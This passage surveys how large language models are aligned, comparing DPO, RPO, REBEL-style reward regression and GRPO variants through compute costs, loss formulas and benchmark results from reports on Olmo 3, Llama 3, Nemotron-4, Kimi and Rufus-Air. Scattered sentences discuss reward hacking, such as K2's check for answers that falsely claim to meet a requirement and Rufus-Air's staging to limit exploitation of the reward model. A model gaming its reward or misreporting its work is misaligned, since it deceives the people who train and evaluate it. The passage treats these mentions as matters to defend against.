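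Few projects publish the compute used by each stage of alignment. The Olmo 3 figures below are for the 32B reasoning model and come from multiplying the reported running times by the number of GPUs. The first reinforcement-learning figure assumes that run used 224 GPUs, as the later one did.

| Project and stage | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Olmo 3, supervised fine-tuning at four learning rates | 37,000 |
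| Olmo 3, DPO, one job in a learning-rate sweep | up to 1,150 |
| Olmo 3, first reinforcement-learning runs (5 days) | 27,000 |
| Olmo 3.1, continued reinforcement learning (21 days) | 113,000 |
| *CantoneseLLM v2*, continued pretraining, fine-tuning and preference optimisation | 327 |
| *CantoneseLLM v2*, reinforcement learning with checkable rewards | 1,697 |
| *CantoneseLLM v2*, failed reinforcement-learning attempts | 775 |

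Ettinger and colleagues assume a price of $2 per GPU-hour. At that price, a DPO job cost at most $2,300, and the 21-day run, which used about 12% as many GPU-hours as the initial pretraining, cost about $226,000. This difference helps to explain why Llama 3's developers cited compute when they chose DPO.

These figures do not measure what each algorithm needs to reach the same quality, because the stages had different data and goals, and developers decide how long each one lasts. Developers usually stop offline DPO after one or two passes over its preference pairs, partly because quality can start to fall even earlier. Reinforcement learning with a reliable checker can keep improving the model for weeks, so developers have a reason to continue.

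### Preference data, reward models and failed runs

The low DPO figure also excludes generating the responses. Ettinger and colleagues built many of their preference pairs by taking the preferred answer from a 32B Qwen3 model and the rejected one from a 0.6B model. This required no human labels, but the models still had to generate the text, and the preference dataset for Olmo 3's chat models covers about 260,000 prompts. Offline methods need this step only once and can reuse the pairs at every learning rate, whereas an online method generates new responses in every run.

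Some work on data does not improve results. Ettinger and colleagues also used a GPT model to judge pairs of responses, and their first attempts to update that process brought no gains and even made the trained model worse.

Human labels are a larger expense. If each comparison takes two minutes, labeling the roughly 92,900 training pairs in the TL;DR dataset takes about 3,100 hours. Both DPO and PPO need these labels.

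Training a reward model adds computation to PPO, and to REBEL or online DPO when they use one. Computing gradients takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so training on a response takes about as much as three forward passes. For each pair of responses, DPO needs the equivalent of six forward passes for the policy and two for the reference model. Training a reward model of the same size needs six, so an epoch takes about three-quarters as much arithmetic as an epoch of DPO. Developers can reuse the reward model in later runs, and tasks with checkable answers don't need one. In the first stage of the Cantonese project, computing the rewards for 150 steps took about 11 seconds.

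Failed attempts accounted for 31% of that project's total compute for reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The first Olmo 3 runs lost at least one of their five days to stability problems. The DPO sweep needed only about 18 hours of computing but took several days because the cluster was unstable. Some of the lost time was therefore due to hardware faults, which a simpler loss function would not have prevented.

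Tuning effort is harder to measure than memory or time. OpenRLHF's developers list eleven implementation choices they use to stabilise PPO, and they set the value network's learning rate 18 times as high as the policy's. REBEL has fewer settings, but its results depend heavily on η. Ettinger and colleagues found reinforcement-learning experiments too long and expensive to test every combination of data and algorithm, so they developed their recipe on models with 7B parameters or fewer and then applied it to a 32B model. DPO allows a much wider search with the same compute, since the GPU-hours used in the 21-day run would have been enough for about 98 DPO jobs.

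## What developers report from full-scale training

Most of the controlled comparisons used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Developers of much larger models name their training method in technical reports and sometimes explain why they chose it. Such a report is good evidence that a method worked at least once in a particular pipeline, but weak evidence that it beat the alternatives, because developers seldom train the same large model twice on the same data and rarely publish failed runs. Their changes to a published loss are often more informative than their praise for it, since they usually made each change to address a problem they had encountered.

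### Llama 3 and six rounds of DPO

Meta aligned Llama 3, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters, with DPO. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the developers also tried PPO and similar algorithms. They found that DPO needed less compute at large scale and performed better, especially on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions when a program can check the result. They give no scores or settings for PPO alongside this claim, so readers cannot tell how well they tuned it.

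The developers still used a reward model after choosing DPO. In each of six rounds, they collected new human comparisons and trained a reward model on all the data so far. They used it to select the best of typically 10 to 30 answers per prompt, then trained the language model on the selected answers with supervised fine-tuning. DPO came last and replaced only the policy-gradient stage.

Llama 3's developers trained with DPO mainly on the newest comparisons, which were collected using the best models from earlier rounds. The pairs therefore stayed fairly close to what the current policy would write, which reduces the coverage problem of purely offline training. Annotators also graded how strongly they preferred one answer, and DPO used only the pairs in the top two of four grades. Llama 3 shows that DPO can succeed with regularly refreshed data and clear preferences, but it is weaker evidence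 for DPO on an old public dataset.

The developers changed the loss in two ways to keep training stable. They first excluded the special tokens that mark the beginning and end of a turn, because including them sometimes made the model repeat the end of its answer or stop abruptly. They attribute this to both responses in a pair containing the same tokens, so that the loss pushes a token's probability up and down at once. They also added a likelihood term on the preferred response, with a weight of 0.2, partly to stop that response's probability from falling. Such a term is the usual remedy for likelihood displacement.

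### Nemotron-4 and the size of the reward gap

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes displacement during DPO training, in which the probability of both responses in a pair fell steadily, even when the preferred one was good. Long training also caused overfitting, and a gain on one benchmark, such as MT-Bench, usually came with a loss on another, such as the general-knowledge test MMLU. NVIDIA too added a likelihood term, and used its reward model to select pairs whose preferred response was worth imitating.

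They then trained further with a new loss, Reward-aware Preference Optimization (RPO). Most of their pairs were synthetic and already had reward scores, and some rejected responses were only slightly worse than the preferred ones. DPO ignores this and can teach the model to avoid good answers. RPO fits the reward gap instead:

D( beta × margin, η × reward gap ),

where η rescales the rewards and was 1 in this project (REBEL uses the same letter for 1/beta). The distance is

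D(a, b) = σ(b) × log( σ(b)/σ(a) ) + (1 − σ(b)) × log( (1 − σ(b))/(1 − σ(a)) ).

The function σ turns each gap into a Bradley–Terry probability, and D is the KL divergence between the two resulting choice distributions. D is zero only when the gaps are equal. The values below are for a pair with a reward gap of 1.

| beta × margin | DPO loss | RPO loss | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.11 | 1 |
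| 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 4 |

DPO rewards the policy for widening the margin past the target, while RPO and squared error penalize it for doing so. If the reward gap is infinite, σ(b) is 1 and RPO becomes DPO. For small gaps, RPO is close to one-eighth of the squared error, so it behaves like REBEL's loss.

RPO and squared error differ most when the reward gap is large. If the gap is 10 and the policy predicts 5, the corresponding probabilities are 0.99995 and 0.993, so RPO barely corrects the policy. Squared error corrects it five times as strongly as it would for a shortfall of 1. RPO is therefore less affected when a reward model overestimates a few large gaps, but it also makes little use of the difference between a large gap and a very large one. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) later presents RPO as a framework that includes DPO and RLOO as special cases.

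The developers ran three rounds of RPO, each starting from the previous round's model and using it as the reference. They report scores after every stage.

| Benchmark | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | RPO, round 1 | RPO, round 2 | RPO, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 7.99 | 7.90 | 8.21 | 8.31 | 8.22 |
| MMLU | 78.3 | 78.4 | 78.5 | 78.6 | 78.7 |
| GSM8K | 87.9 | 88.5 | 91.1 | 91.8 | 92.3 |
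| HumanEval (code) | 66.5 | 67.1 | 70.7 | 68.3 | 73.2 |
| IFEval, whole prompt correct | 61.4 | 61.7 | 78.2 | 79.9 | 79.9 |

DPO barely changed the scores, while the first RPO round raised IFEval by 16.5 points. Much of that jump may come from the new examples rather than from fitting reward gaps, because DPO used 160,000 examples and RPO used 300,000 with a looser quality filter. The table includes no run that continued DPO on the larger dataset, which would have helped separate the effect of the loss from that of the data.

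It is also unclear how closely the policy matched the reward gaps, because the developers tuned beta between 0.001 and 1 without saying which value they chose. With a reward gap of 1, a beta of 1 gives a target margin of 1, while a beta of 0.001 gives a target margin of 1,000, which a policy could hardly reach.

### Kimi's squared loss

Moonshot AI has used reward regression for its Kimi models, including one with about a trillion parameters. Du, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, derive their loss from mirror descent. They start from the same objective as REBEL but replace the partition-function term in its exact solution with the average reward of the responses to the same prompt. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes the same loss for the larger model:

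( r(y) − average reward − beta × log(π(y)/old(y)) )²,

averaged over the group (the Kimi developers write tau for beta). Ritter and colleagues place this method alongside REBEL as a squared regression with a group baseline.

A little algebra shows how close it is to REBEL. Averaged over a group, Kimi's loss equals

variance of [ r(y) − beta × log(π(y)/old(y)) ] + beta² × (average log-ratio)².

The first part of Kimi's loss is half the average REBEL loss over pairs from the group. The second part penalises any change in the average log-probability of the sampled responses, so it discourages a general fall in their probability. If every response in a group becomes a third as likely, REBEL's loss does not change, but Kimi's rises by 1.2 at beta = 1.

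This protection has a price, because the exact mirror-descent update lowers the average log-ratio somewhat. If the policy can represent any distribution, Kimi's loss is lowest when every response satisfies

r(y) − average reward = beta × log(π(y)/old(y)) + λ × π(y)/old(y),

with λ chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. That is the same form as the combined KL and chi-squared penalty proposed against reward hacking, so the update is more cautious about large increases than mirror descent is. In the earlier maths example, where two of eight answers were correct and beta was 1, this is why the share of correct answers rose to 45% instead of 47.5%. *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (2026) describes the effect as a regularisation that comes from the approximation itself.

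The K2 developers added three things to help the model improve at all kinds of task. They set a length limit for each type of task and penalised answers that exceeded it. They mixed in a supervised loss on hand-selected examples, so that the model would not forget what it had learned from them. They sampled at a high temperature early in training to find varied solutions, and lowered it later.

These additions make it hard to attribute the results to the squared loss alone. For example, the supervised loss may partly serve as a KL penalty towards the original model, which the regression lacks. The description of the algorithm also includes no comparison with PPO or GRPO and no value for beta, so readers can't tell whether training came near the regression's targets.

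The regression, too, was partly off-policy. To avoid waiting for very long answers, the software paused them and resumed them in the next round. Two versions of the policy therefore wrote parts of such an answer, while the formula assumes that a single old version wrote all of it. K2's training evidently worked despite this mismatch.

### Learned and verified rewards in Kimi's training

A program that checks mathematical answers may fail to recognise a correct one written in an unusual form, so for *Kimi k1.5*, Du, Gao and colleagues trained models to compare answers with a known solution. In spot checks, a model that gave a score directly was right 84.4% of the time, and one that reasoned first was right 98.5%. They used the second model in training.

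If a quarter of the policy's answers are correct, and the grader errs equally often on correct and incorrect ones, then 36% of the rewarded answers are wrong with the less accurate grader, compared with 4% with the more accurate one.

For K2, the developers combined checks by programs with several kinds of learned judgement.

| Task | Source of the reward |
|---|---|
| Maths, science and logic | comparison with a known answer |
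| Programming | running the code against tests |
| Following instructions | programs for length and style, a language model for subtler requirements |
| Faithfulness to sources | a trained judge that finds unsupported claims |
| Safety | a language model that decides whether an attack succeeded |
| Creative writing and open questions | K2 itself, comparing its own answers in pairs |

The developers list the first five under verifiable rewards, although three of them rely at least partly on a model's judgement. They knew a policy could exploit this. The instruction-following tasks include a separate check for answers that falsely claim to have met a requirement.

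K2 scores open-ended answers against written rubrics, some of which are meant to prevent reward hacking. The developers first trained it as a judge on preference data, then kept updating the judge during reinforcement learning with tasks whose results a program could check. They argue that this also grounds its judgement on subjective tasks. It may help, but it isn't obvious that learning to recognise correct programs makes a model better at judging poems. A policy and a judge that come from the same model may also miss the same flaws.

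### Preference training followed by reinforcement learning

Other developers use these families of methods in sequence. The Allen Institute for AI trained Tülu 3 with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO with log-ratios averaged over response length, and finally PPO on tasks with checkable answers. The developers found that PPO scored about as well as DPO in the preference stage but needed more compute.

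Olmo 3 follows the same order, with a version of GRPO in the last stage that has no KL penalty and does not divide by the standard deviation. Ettinger and colleagues found that fine-tuning on only the preferred answers, which came from a strong model, made the policy worse, while DPO on those answers paired with a weak model's answers improved it. The model trained with DPO was also a better starting point for reinforcement learning than the fine-tuned one. This recipe therefore uses DPO to prepare the model for policy-gradient training, not to replace it.

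Cohere built Command A (2025) by combining several separately trained expert models into one. Near the end of training, Cohere then alternated between offline preference training and an online method called Contrastive Policy Gradient. Despite its name, that method is close to REBEL, a reward-regression method, because it follows the gradient of a squared loss on differences in KL-penalised reward.

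### Rufus-Air and the choice of prompts

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent pipeline in unusual detail, including some of its failures. The team at Amazon started from the base model of GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion parameters and uses 12 billion for each token. After supervised fine-tuning, they ran seven stages of reinforcement learning, each starting from the previous stage's model. The stages covered reasoning, programming, instruction following, three kinds of tool use, and finally general answer quality.

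The developers ordered the training stages largely by how easily a policy could exploit the reward. Reasoning and programming came first because programs check the results. The stage with a learned reward model came last, to limit the time the policy had to learn to exploit it.

Chang and colleagues used GSPO for reasoning and programming. GSPO is a relative of GRPO that computes and clips the probability ratio for a whole response. They chose it because it is more stable on long answers from mixture-of-experts models such as theirs. In these models, the generator and the trainer can send the same token through different parts of the network, so the software recorded which parts the generator used and used the same ones in training. They conclude that the selection of prompts mattered more than the details of the policy gradient, though they did not test this with a full comparison of algorithms.

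They ran one controlled test while training the model to search the web. The two runs differed only in whether the advantages were divided by the group's standard deviation. The run without the division scored higher on held-out questions at every matched evaluation. Its scores ranged from 55.8 to 64.8, compared with 49.7 to 58.7 for the run with the division.

This is probably because the division amplifies noise in the grades when the answers to a question score almost equally. One pair of runs is limited evidence, but it supports the change to GRPO that Olmo 3's developers also made.

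For the last stage, Chang and colleagues trained with GRPO against Skywork-Reward-V2, a public reward model with 8 billion parameters. They preferred GRPO to DPO because it applies the reward to the policy's own answers rather than to a fixed dataset. Their reasoning agrees with the evidence for fresh samples, but they report no DPO run for comparison. Their experiments with different prompts gave very different results.

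| Prompts | Result |
|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's Helpful & Harmless data), unfiltered | programming and instruction following became noticeably worse |
| HelpSteer3 | reward rose slowly, while scientific reasoning and instruction following regressed |
| Instruction-following and tool-use tasks | the reward model could not judge the answers reliably |
| HH-RLHF, filtered | answer quality rose, and other monitored scores moved by at most 1.3 points |

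HelpSteer3 was the more varied dataset, and its labelled pairs had the largest average gap in reward. It still failed because its complex instructions were too hard for the reward model to score consistently. When choosing prompts, developers therefore have to consider how reliably the reward model can score them, as well as how well they cover users' needs.

The filter removed examples with empty or broken responses, about a third of the original HH-RLHF set, even though training used only the prompts. With the remaining 75,815 prompts, the model's win rate on Arena-Hard v2 rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative-writing prompts. The official GLM-4.5-Air model, which another team trained from the same base, still did better on creative writing, at 60.3%.

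A length penalty lowered the reward of overlong answers only if their raw score was positive. The reward model's zero point is arbitrary, so adding a constant to every score would change which long answers lose reward.

Chang and colleagues wanted this stage to make answers harmless as well as concise and helpful. None of the benchmarks they list measures harmful answers or needless refusals, so their results do not show whether it made answers harmless.

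They say their order of stages worked, but they do not claim to have shown it was the best. They did not try the main alternative they mention, for which they cite DeepSeek-V4 (2026). That approach trains a separate expert model for each field, then uses all the experts to teach a single model on samples that the single model generates.

Chang and colleagues complain that even developers of open models usually omit the details another team would need to repeat the training, with Tülu 3 as one of the few exceptions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose even less about their leading models. Their system cards describe capabilities, safety tests and safeguards at length but rarely report the loss, the strength of the KL penalty or the runs that failed. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much policy gradients, direct preference methods or reward regression contributed to the most capable models.
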